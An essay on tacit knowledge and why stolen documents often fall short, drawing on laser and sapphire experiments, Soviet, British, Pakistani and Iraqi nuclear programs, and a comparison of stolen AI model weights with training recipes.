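# Tacit knowledge and the limits of document theft in nuclear weapons and AI

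## Why might a stolen document not be enough?

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that nobody has put into words, diagrams or code, and that perhaps nobody can. Since the 1990s, sociologists and historians have used the idea to explain why states that held another country's nuclear bomb design, through theft or as a gift, still needed years of work to build a bomb. The idea has a newer application in artificial intelligence, where a thief might take a written account of how a company trained a model or the finished model itself. These two thefts may differ greatly in value.

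Iran's enrichment program is a small example of the problem. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning very fast, and a slight imbalance will destroy one. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), Iranian engineers had all the materials they needed and plenty of information about how to build the machines, yet a significant number went out of balance and broke apart. The engineers eventually traced the fault to a detail of how technicians handled the parts during assembly, which had seemed too trivial to matter. Carrigan says Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work.

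A few weeks is not long, and the detail would fit on a single line of a manual, so this was hardly a deep skill. Much of what is called tacit knowledge is like this, and only a limited version of the claim is sensible. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, doubts that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop an illicit weapons program, but expects such a program to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

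### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from ordinary skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or even while believing a wrong explanation. Polanyi thought she attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts without focusing on them. If she gave those acts her full attention, she could no longer ride. He thought recognising a face or diagnosing a disease worked the same way, which is why medical students have to see patients to learn to recognise the diseases their textbooks describe.

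Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully convey. In his view, instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering in the process what the teacher could not tell. He also had a political purpose, because, as Dennis recounts, he feared state control of science, and no state could possess knowledge this personal.

Carrigan takes her definitions from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi, whose 1995 article on nuclear weapons was reprinted as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated completely in that way, so documents and computer files alone cannot convey it. This definition includes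 both knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been and knowledge that can't be written down, which present very different obstacles to a thief.

### Copying a laser

The classic evidence that documents can fall short comes from the sociologist Harry Collins's study of lasers. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970 after two years of secrecy. The device was small and fairly cheap, at between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would own. Someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the staff of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique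 to Britain.

Much had been written about the laser by then. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. Every laboratory that succeeded after the Canadians had dealt with one whose laser already worked, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, somebody went to work at the source laboratory for a time. Two attempts to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

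In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what builders could learn from a visit. Those who worked from a circuit diagram put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, as anyone would. This made the wire from it to the upper electrode too long, and the laser would not fire. Builders who had seen a working laser copied the complicated metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected, but not that the length of a wire matters.

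Instructions could also make the work seem harder than it was. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to be that precise found the job impossible. Another shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Even after visiting a source laboratory, scientists often failed to build a working laser, because the source laboratories did not fully understand what made their own lasers work. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate, and gave up.

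Collins acknowledged that a new experimental technique was probably an unusually good place to see tacit knowledge at work, and he did not claim that building the laser from written sources alone was impossible, since a laboratory could always reinvent it. The study is also an imperfect guide to theft, because the early articles left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Secrecy therefore partly explains why the published articles failed, and a thief who took the Canadians' files might have done better than a reader of their papers. How much better depends on why the remaining information was missing from the articles.

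### Why knowledge is missing from a document

Sometimes people withhold knowledge. The laser builders did this politely, for example by showing a visitor only part of the apparatus, or by answering every question truthfully but volunteering nothing. Theft is most useful against this kind of omission, because a detail that a laboratory keeps out of its publications may well be in its notebooks and drawings.

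Other details are missing because nobody thought to record them. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes two ways this happens. An expert and a learner may focus on different things, so the expert does not see what needs explaining and the learner does not know what to ask. The expert may also do something out of habit without realising that it matters. The capacitor wire and the Iranian assembly fault are both examples of unrecorded details. Even stealing every file would not reveal such details, because the files never contained them. Trial and error can recover them, though this takes time and breaks equipment, and whoever recovers them can then write them down.

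Some skill also stays out of documents even when people try to write it down. The main case in Collins's paper is a measurement on sapphire. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that a sapphire crystal kept vibrating for an exceptionally long time once set in motion. Laboratories in the United States, Britain and Australia tried to match this result, but none did until the summer of 1999. Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement succeeded only after a second visit and another week of work.

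Part of the skill was in greasing the thread that held the crystal. The Russians wrote openly in one of their books that a fatty film is important, and suggested pork fat, but no book could convey how much to use. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. An experimenter who had mastered the technique told Collins it was a matter of feel, from having done it before. The Glasgow group also learned patience. They had tended to accept a figure once a morning's runs agreed, whereas the Russian would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

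A stolen document helps least when the work depends on skill like this, because the thief also needs a practitioner or a great deal of practice. The obstacle was not permanent, though. A member of the Glasgow team soon repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present, and an Australian group briefly reported a replication. Collins allowed for a harder category of tacit knowledge, abilities that nobody may ever spell out, such as forming acceptable sentences in one's native language. He found none of these passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general culture of physics. He has since said that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is", as quoted by Kiesling (2010) in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*. The sapphire case supports him, since most of what Glasgow lacked was ordinary knowledge that was hard to get only because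 the two groups were far apart.

### From "golden hands" to a purchased machine

What counts as tacit changes over time, partly through codification, which makes tacit knowledge explicit. As a field matures, its practitioners work out which habits matter and why, and put them in the manual. The laser literature was already becoming more explicit when Collins wrote. One later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

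The other route is black-boxing, in which somebody builds the skill into a product that others can buy and use. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying stretches of DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", who had the training and experience to make the reaction work. Manufacturers later standardised the process, and laboratories now buy a machine, though they still have to train their staff to use it. Cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator, have a similar history. In the 1930s other laboratories often could not build one without a student of their inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though his group had published many papers. Today a company can order an accelerator for industrial use.

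A product on the open market can help someone with a stolen design more than another thousand pages would. A skill that took the original team years to develop may be for sale by the time of the theft, in which case its absence from the plans matters little. The thief still needs a willing seller and staff who can use the product. So the same documents could be nearly useless to one country and very useful to another, or to the same country twenty years later.

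### What a fission bomb needs

A fission bomb releases energy through a chain reaction in which neutrons split atomic nuclei. To build one, a country needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), a design, and the ability to make the parts. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. The Nagasaki bomb used a more complicated implosion design, in which explosives compress a core of fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the design of a fission bomb is fully public at this level of generality.

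The physicists behind the first bombs expected the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned his friend Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the bomb, arguing that putting one together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans for the laboratory, from late 1942, provided for 43 people, including the secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was around 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from practical tasks that had looked simple. This is good evidence that turning an idea into a weapon is hard, but weaker evidence that a stolen design would not be enough, because a thief with a finished design starts much further along than Los Alamos did.

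### Two predictions

MacKenzie and Spinardi saw that the spread of nuclear weapons could test whether tacit knowledge matters. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with fissile material, the published physics, a detailed diagram and practical instructions should find it straightforward to build a basic bomb. If tacit knowledge matters, they expected re-creating the skill to be about as hard as creating it was the first time, because no complete set of instructions exists to copy. They also expected attempted copies to differ from the original, because people will fill gaps in the instructions differently, even when they mean to reproduce the bomb exactly. The Soviet Union is one obvious test case, because it had the physicist Klaus Fuchs's description of the American implosion bomb.

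Neither prediction is as clear-cut as it sounds, because other things can speed up a second program even if the documents are not enough. People who copy have at least one advantage over people who invent, since they know the thing can be done. A physicist who had helped build helium-neon lasers told Collins that lining one up took so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing it could work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that earlier bomb programs give later ones useful information about how hard the task is, that a country can draw skill from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude bomb.

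A slow program does not prove that its builders lacked tacit knowledge either, since a shortage of fissile material would cause the same delay. A copy may also differ from its original because its builders wanted something different or had different materials. The date of a country's first test is therefore weak evidence. It is more useful to know what its scientists and engineers were doing in the years before the test, and whether they meant to change the design they had.

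### Model weights and training recipes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called the model weights. An automatic process adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model trains on data. The final weights are ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies them can run the model with standard software and suitable hardware, as people have done with leaked weights, without knowing how the developer produced them.

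The training recipe consists of the methods, data choices, settings and software the developer used to produce the model. It contains many algorithmic insights, which are techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the recipe is written down in code and internal reports, and some may exist only as the judgement of the people who ran the training. A thief who takes the recipe still has to train a model, which requires data, a great deal of computing power and any skill that the files lack. In this respect, the recipe is like a bomb design. Stolen weights are more like the PCR machine, because the developer's skill has already gone into the product, and whoever holds it doesn't need that skill as long as the model does what they want.

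## How much did the American bomb design help the Soviet Union and Britain?

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union and Britain each set out to copy the implosion bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet team worked from stolen documents and included nobody who had worked on the original. The British team included scientists who had been at Los Alamos but who had left their written records behind. Both countries repeated much of the American work and took longer than the Americans had.

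### What Fuchs handed over

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, worked closely on the design of the Nagasaki bomb's core. He was a committed communist who passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. In September 1945 he met Harry Gold, an American chemist and courier. The following month Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

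Historians disagree about how detailed the material was. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the Princeton historian Michael Gordin said that Soviet spies gathered about 1,000 pages of very pertinent information from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program. He thought one of the most valuable items was a warning that the simple gun design used in the Hiroshima bomb would not work with plutonium, so a plutonium bomb had to use implosion. Both Fuchs and Ted Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, reported this, but Gordin said they gave only the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas.

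Documents Russia has since published suggest the Soviet Union had much more than the basic idea. *Soviet drawings of an American bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces drawings from two 1946 Soviet reports that contain American information. The January drawing is a schematic and not to scale. The June drawings, which the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, sent to Beria, show the bomb layer by layer. They originally included exact measurements, which the Russian publishers removed, and many of their captions are in English. Even so, Wellerstein thinks drawings like these could only guide a program's research, because building a bomb from a drawing takes many more steps.

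The stolen material was rich in explicit knowledge and also went well beyond the bomb itself. *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023) draws on hundreds of Soviet documents published since the late 1990s. In the summer of 1944, Soviet military intelligence delivered equipment drawings, test records and companies' production instructions from the first American reactor. In 1948, another report gave dimensions and design data for several standard types of American bomb.

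### Who was allowed to read it

The Soviet intelligence services long kept most of what they had to themselves. According to Zhang, military intelligence asked the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1942 whether foreign work on nuclear weapons was credible. The Academy replied that it knew nothing about foreign research and thought a weapon unlikely during the war. Kurchatov first read the files that November and quickly concluded that Soviet research was behind in every respect. Zhang thinks this secrecy considerably delayed the decision to start a program.

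Few people had access to the material even after the program began. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all of it, according to Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*. Gordin says the heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies could see some of it after signing a promise not to share it.

Kurchatov therefore had to use the intelligence without revealing that it existed. According to a summary of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, and his physicists then investigated them independently. Many Soviet scientists must have repeated American work without knowing it.

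Kurchatov could ask for more information when the stolen papers weren't enough. Zhang describes him listing the subjects on which he wanted more detail, and the intelligence services trying to get it. Fuchs kept supplying information until the summer of 1948, by which time he was working at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. But these requests helped only if the Soviet scientists knew what was missing, and Soviet engineers couldn't watch the Americans work in person.

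### Why the copy took four years

Yuli Khariton, the physicist who led the Soviet design team, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. They had already started their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. They had good reason to be cautious, because Beria had overseen thousands of executions in the 1930s and expected results.

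Soviet physicists were able to design a bomb themselves, but the American design had already been proven to work and theirs had not. Zhang reports that when the 1948 intelligence on American bombs arrived, Kurchatov thought it worth studying but believed his own proposed design was more effective. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested an improved bomb with half the weight and twice the explosive power of its copy of the American design, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

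The Soviet Union exploded its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work, and that his colleagues "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. Even with a description of the finished bomb, Khariton underestimated the job, as the founders of Los Alamos had. When he asked for 70 people to staff the new weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, officials asked why he needed so many. He turned out to need many times that number.

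Engineering seems to have caused more trouble than physics. The team struggled to make large explosive charges of even quality, to set them off uniformly, and to build an electrical system that fired them all at once. The scientists had little experience of production on this scale. In 1948 the project brought in General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, as Khariton's deputy in charge of engineering. Another senior engineer, V. I. Alferov, took over the electrical work.

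Neither engineer had worked on the American bomb, but their experience was evidently useful anyway. This suggests that part of what Khariton's physicists lacked was ordinary engineering skill that the Soviet Union already had elsewhere. Lacking such skill is a real obstacle for a group of physicists with a stolen drawing, but a much smaller one for a state that can transfer experienced engineers to the project.

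Much of the four years also went on building an industry to produce plutonium, which a bomb design does nothing to speed up.

### What the documents did supply

Hiroshima had shown everyone that a nuclear bomb was possible. Fuchs gave the Soviet team a particular design that had already worked, which let them skip some of the searching the Americans had done. Los Alamos had planned on a plutonium gun from its opening in 1943 until July 1944, when it abandoned the gun and turned in earnest to implosion. Khariton's team did not have to repeat that attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that Fuchs's data, together with what the Americans had published, gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

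Before the war, Soviet physicists had settled on a different type of reactor from those the Americans and British later pursued. Zhang says that here too, intelligence led them to change direction within a year of starting the program. He also says that detailed reports on one method of enriching uranium let them skip the early experiments.

The documents also let the scientists check their own results. A large set of Soviet calculations, completed in early 1944, agreed with the spies' figures, and in May Kurchatov reported that the way to make a bomb was now clear. A team working alone would have had to wait for an experiment, and perhaps for the bomb test itself, to be as confident. This kind of help is easy to overlook because the team still has to do every step of the work.

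Some of the most useful documents were public. On 12 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. Gordin thinks espionage mattered less than people suppose, largely because open sources like this one revealed so much, including how many plants the program needed and the basic order of the processes. The Soviet government translated the report and distributed it widely, so far more of its engineers and workers could learn from it than from anything Fuchs provided.

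### How much time did the spies save?

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet program fall between six months and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the program, told an interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He added that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* puts the saving at six months to two years. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years.

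These figures agree fairly well, but they all depend on a guess about when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without the spies. One basis for that guess is forecasts by people who did not know how much had leaked. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast by physicists that the Soviet Union would need about five years, or until 1951. American intelligence estimated in the same year that the bomb might come between 1950 and 1953. It actually came in 1949, so these forecasts imply a saving of one to four years.

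Other well-informed people made very different forecasts, though. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years. The Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir told Congress in late 1945 that it would need two and a half, and by his forecast the Soviet bomb was late even with the spies' help. Arthur Compton, another laureate, said in 1948 that the bomb was at least four years away but that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Gordin points out that the forecasters did not know when the Soviet program had started or how much uranium it could find. Any estimate of the time saved depends on a forecast like these and can't be much more reliable than that forecast.

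In comments below his essay *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) says the Soviet saving is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists also redid all the work independently. He adds that producing fissile material is most of the work of making a bomb, and that the Soviet Union had to figure out most of that for itself. Holloway's account of Kurchatov's seminars also suggests that work was repeated, since physicists who don't know that an answer exists will spend time finding it. However, Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he wrote before most of the Russian documents were available.

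Zhang had those documents and rates the help more highly. He gives no figure either, but concludes that the Soviet Union would have needed considerably more time and resources to complete all the research alone. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov disagree in *The Khariton version* (1993), where they reject the claim that the first Soviet bomb was the achievement of the intelligence services rather than the physicists.

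Khariton had a stake in this question. In the early 1990s, former intelligence officers were claiming credit for the bomb, which angered the scientists. They responded by publishing secret records to show what they had done themselves. History Today notes that the scientists freely admitted that intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but insisted that it left many questions open. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior official in the Russian foreign intelligence service, gives them some support in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, where he says that an atomic bomb is not something one could "look at and copy, just like that".

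Zhang and Khariton may disagree less than they seem to. Zhang's clearest examples of skipped experiments come from the early research on reactors and uranium enrichment, where intelligence could have saved a good deal of time. Khariton was talking about the bomb itself, where intelligence could have saved little time because his team had to make parts that worked. On this reading, a total saving of one or two years is plausible, which is large for a program that took four years after receiving the design.

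### Was the work repeated out of distrust?

Khariton's remark about doing all the same calculations and experiments is ambiguous evidence for tacit knowledge. A team may repeat work because it lacks a skill, because it doesn't trust the answer it has, or because most of its members have never seen the answer. Only a lack of skill would support the argument that documents are not enough.

The documents let the Soviet team drop some approaches, but distrust of them also created extra work. Beria worried that the Americans or British had planted false information, and he remained suspicious of his own sources. Schweber and colleagues say the project set up entirely separate parallel efforts to check what the spies had reported. Kurchatov had been running calculations to check the spies' data since 1943.

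Distrust explains the repeated calculations better than it explains the rest of the repeated work. A calculation is explicit knowledge, so a physicist who trusted the American result could have used it. Redoing the calculations does teach physicists how the bomb behaves and lets them judge what happens if a part comes out slightly wrong, but there is no sign that this was the main reason for redoing them.

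Distrust explains the engineering troubles much less well. If Beria had believed every word Fuchs wrote, the explosives workers would still have had to learn to make charges of even quality, and the electrical engineers to build a firing system that worked. Some testing would also have been necessary, because no American document could show whether a Soviet part was good.

It is hard to say how much of the four years each of these causes explains. Secrecy and suspicion probably explain much of the repeated theory and laboratory physics, and a thief who trusted the documents and shared them freely might have saved more time than the Soviet Union did. Britain's program is a useful comparison because it did not have Beria's problems.

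### Britain's manual from memory

British scientists did some of the earliest serious work on the bomb, and more than twenty of them later joined Los Alamos, where they worked across its divisions. American law ended the collaboration in 1946. When Britain started its own program in 1947, it decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb, as the Soviet Union had. An agreement with the Americans had required the British to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so some of the British scientists who had worked there helped write "a working manual" from memory. They hoped it would let Britain duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work".

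Fuchs was the most useful contributor to the British project. His memory of Los Alamos was exceptionally good because he had been reporting on it to the Soviet Union, and unlike his colleagues he had taken written material with him. He was thus the main source for both the British and the Soviet copies of the American bomb. According to Dennis, the difference was that Britain had access to Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had only his documents. Britain lost that access in early 1950, when he confessed to spying, more than two years before its first test.

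The British team had no reason to doubt that its information was genuine and could talk to the people who had supplied it, but the project still took five years, until 1952. The first plans, from November 1944, were for fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the program had over 5,000 non-industrial staff. This comparison overstates the manual's shortcomings, because only about a fifth of those people worked on weapons. Other government bodies were also slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material than the Americans.

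The British difficulties had several causes, only some of which involved tacit knowledge. The simplest was missing paperwork. The team had to repeat experiments because the detailed numerical results were still at Los Alamos. Those results were explicit knowledge, and a stolen file would have supplied them. Britain was probably worse off than the Soviet Union in this respect.

Other gaps came from parts of the work that no member of the British group had done. Their knowledge of plutonium metal was "sketchy", apart from a few convenient tricks for handling it, and none of them knew how to make the vessels for casting it. They also had to do a lot of work on the chemistry of polonium, another radioactive metal that the bomb required. The Americans who had worked on these problems could presumably have written down much of what they knew. The manual lacked this knowledge because its writers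 had never had it, so its absence is weak evidence that it could not be put into words.

The best evidence for tacit knowledge comes from areas where the British felt sure of themselves. They understood how the explosive charges should work but, despite much effort, could not cast them without uneven shrinkage. They often had to invent techniques for building the electrical firing circuits, which the women on the production line then had to practise until they perfected them. Former Los Alamos scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principle very clearly, but did not necessarily know how to make each component. Better production notes might have helped here too, but probably would not have removed the need for practice.

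The first British bomb also departed from the American design, for well-documented safety reasons. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. They then worried that a chain reaction might start accidentally during assembly. In September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly decided to change the core, and the team changed it again in 1951. The final version was more sensitive to small faults in the explosives, and the team could not be confident in it until the summer of 1952.

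Penney's decision to change the American design is poor evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that gaps in the instructions would make copies differ. His team knew what the design was, but wanted a bomb they could carry more safely. The redesign must also have accounted for some of the five years. The Soviet copy does not support the prediction much either, since those involved said it had only "minor differences" from the American bomb. If anything, it shows that a team with good documents and enough fear of failure can reproduce a design quite closely.

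### Documents without people, and people without documents

The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb and Britain took five, but this is weak evidence that documents are worth more than people, because Stalin gave the bomb enormous priority while the British program had to compete for staff and money. The kinds of problems each team ran into are more informative than the dates.

Both teams had difficulty making the explosives and the electrical firing system, although the Soviets had detailed drawings and the British had people who had been at Los Alamos. Distrust cannot fully explain the Soviet difficulties, because the British had no Beria to make them doubt their information. These shared difficulties are the strongest support for the idea of tacit knowledge in the two cases. Dennis goes further and concludes that both countries had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge. That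 fits the production work, but much of what they redid was explicit knowledge, including British experiments whose results the Americans already had on file and Soviet calculations that Beria's caution required.

The British case also shows why having some of the original people may not help much. Collins's laser builders could often get what they needed from one laboratory with a working laser, because a few people there had built the whole device. At Los Alamos, the skill was spread across a very large technical staff, most of whom worked on narrow tasks. The twenty or so British scientists knew the overall design and their own parts of the work, and much of the overall design was also in the documents Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Both countries lacked the experience of the many other people who had made the parts.

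## What did Pakistan, Iraq and Libya gain from designs and equipment they were given or bought?

The Soviet Union and Britain had heavy industry and some of the world's best physicists. Pakistan, Iraq and Libya had far less of both, but they started decades later, when there was much more information to copy and equipment to buy. Pakistan built a bomb. Libya never came close to building one, and Iraq still had no finished design after about fifteen years of work.

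### Khan's centrifuge drawings

Pakistan began its weapons program in about 1972 and received foreign knowledge about enriching uranium and, separately, about the bomb itself. The enrichment knowledge came from Urenco, a company that British, Dutch and West German partners founded in 1971 to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a laboratory under contract to the Dutch partner. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, he gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 and had information on several models by the time he left for Pakistan in 1975. A veteran of the program said Khan saw so much because the Dutch were in a hurry to set up a German machine. American officials discovered the theft in the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2010), a research institute in Washington.

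Besides the drawings, Khan brought what he had learned from people who had pioneered the European centrifuges, and he knew which firms supplied the parts. But he was not one of the designers, and the political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the drawings were incomplete and inaccurate, and showed a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They also did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Without those reasons, an engineer can't tell which tolerances matter, as Collins's laser builders found with their electrodes.

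Montgomery argues that the theft delayed Pakistan's program. Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler centrifuge, and switching to Khan's forced them to change all their enrichment plans. The new machine was too complicated for Pakistani industry, so the program depended on parts from abroad. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a scholar of centrifuge programs, that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two years on average.

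This comparison probably overstates how much the drawings delayed Pakistan. Pakistan might not have managed the simpler machine in two years either, since its industry was weak, as Montgomery himself describes. Its uranium and plutonium teams also competed in damaging ways, and nobody supervised Khan closely. His centrifuges eventually enriched enough uranium for several weapons, which Pakistan tested in 1998.

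### A tested bomb design from China

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb, reportedly a uranium implosion warhead that China had tested in 1966. The date is less certain. Declassified American documents collected by the National Security Archive (2004) refer to Chinese help with weapons-related projects in 1977. In 1982 Chinese diplomats refused to give American officials an "unequivocal answer" about nuclear weapons aid. A 1983 State Department report concluded that the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material and "possibly also nuclear weapon design", according to the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

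The most specific account is Khan's, which the Washington Post reported in 2009. As the Daily Beast's *Pakistan's Dirty Nuclear Secret* summarises it, the Pakistani military flew home from the Chinese city of Urumqi with a blueprint of a tested weapon and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. In return, Khan had shared European centrifuge technology with China, whose enrichment program was lagging. Dennis dates the transfer from China to 1982.

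American officials judged that Pakistan took several years to master implosion even after receiving a proven design. One of them reportedly said a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis thinks the design had a minimal effect on Pakistan's speed, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb. The Daily Beast's summary says the design helped speed Pakistan up. Both could be right if it saved some searching but little practical work, as seems to have happened in the Soviet Union.

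If Khan's account is accurate, Pakistan comes closer than any other country to meeting the conditions of MacKenzie and Spinardi's proposed test. From 1982 it would have had a tested design and enough fissile material for two bombs, so a delay after that would suggest that it lacked the skill to build one. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Pakistan-China* (1985), a cable from that December, discusses reports that Pakistan had acquired a weapon in October, which would mean a delay of about three years. But these were only reports, and Khan had an interest in making his trade with China look valuable. Pakistan may also have chosen to keep the donated uranium in reserve.

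According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, State Department intelligence thought by early summer 1981 that Pakistan was "probably capable of producing a workable device", but expected a shortage of fissile material to prevent a test until 1983. If this was correct, Pakistan already had most of the skill it needed before the 1982 gift, and the design came too late to make much difference. This conflicts with the later judgement that Pakistan needed years to master the Chinese design, so either at least one of the two is wrong or they refer to different kinds of bomb.

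China's help also went beyond documents. According to the Nuclear Museum, China invited Pakistani scientists to Beijing and tested a Pakistani bomb at its own test site in May 1990. Pakistan also practised at home with "cold tests", which use a nuclear device without its fissile material. It began a series of them in the early 1980s and ran more than 20 others over the next decade. Because Pakistan had so much contact and practice, its success is weak evidence of how much the blueprint alone would have helped.

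### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq's program is unusually well documented because international inspectors examined it in detail after the 1991 Gulf War. It had plenty of money and computing power, and a fairly large number of trained scientists and engineers. Its staff thoroughly searched the published literature and obtained computer programs useful for weapons work. Carrigan says the centrifuge team benefited from a 1960 report by Gernot Zippe, the engineer behind the basic design of modern centrifuges. Companies in at least seven countries sold Iraq equipment, including specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras, although some orders never arrived.

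Iraq's program was a good test of black-boxing, since it could buy machines that the early weapons programs had to build for themselves. By 1991, it still had not settled on a design. Seized documents showed at least five, which David Dorn, an American weapons designer, called "all primitive", though he thought each improved on the last. The Iraqis had not yet tested a complete implosion system, even without fissile material. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2001), their work on the explosives and electronics suffered considerable setbacks and had not succeeded after several years.

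Some of Iraq's trouble came from the size of the bomb, which was probably meant for a missile and so had less room for explosives than the early American bombs. The designers doubted that they could get a good implosion within that limit, and they compensated in a way that Western experts thought reckless. One inspector thought it would be dangerous to be near the bomb if it fell off a desk. A team willing to accept a heavier weapon might have settled on a design sooner.

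MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that purchased machines still require tacit knowledge, and they cite an assessment that a lack of skilled personnel was Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". Iraq lacked bomb-making experience, but it also had fewer experienced engineers in other industries to call on than the Soviet Union did. Its difficulties therefore show that equipment needs capable users, but not how much of the missing skill was specific to nuclear weapons.

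Iraq was also short of fissile material. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, and Iraq turned to the harder task of enriching uranium. One of its methods used calutrons, a type of machine the Manhattan Project had built in the 1940s. Dennis says intelligence agencies misjudged the program because they expected Iraq to build on other countries' progress rather than repeat the Manhattan Project.

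At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked with Urenco, helped Iraq in person to design and develop its centrifuges. They also supplied blueprints for an early Urenco centrifuge and nearly all the blueprints for a much more advanced one. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Iraq nevertheless planned to build a plant of 500 machines based on the early model, which was not due to be running until 1996. Iraq evidently thought it could build only the older machine.

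How close Iraq came to a bomb is still in dispute. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks) that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. If she is right, the war stopped a program that was slowly acquiring the skill it lacked.

### Khan's customers

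Khan also sold what he knew, through a network that supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before Western governments broke it up in 2003. The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010) says it is unclear how far senior Pakistani officials were involved. Khan claimed either that he had permission or that the network acted without him, and the Pakistani government denied authorising the sales.

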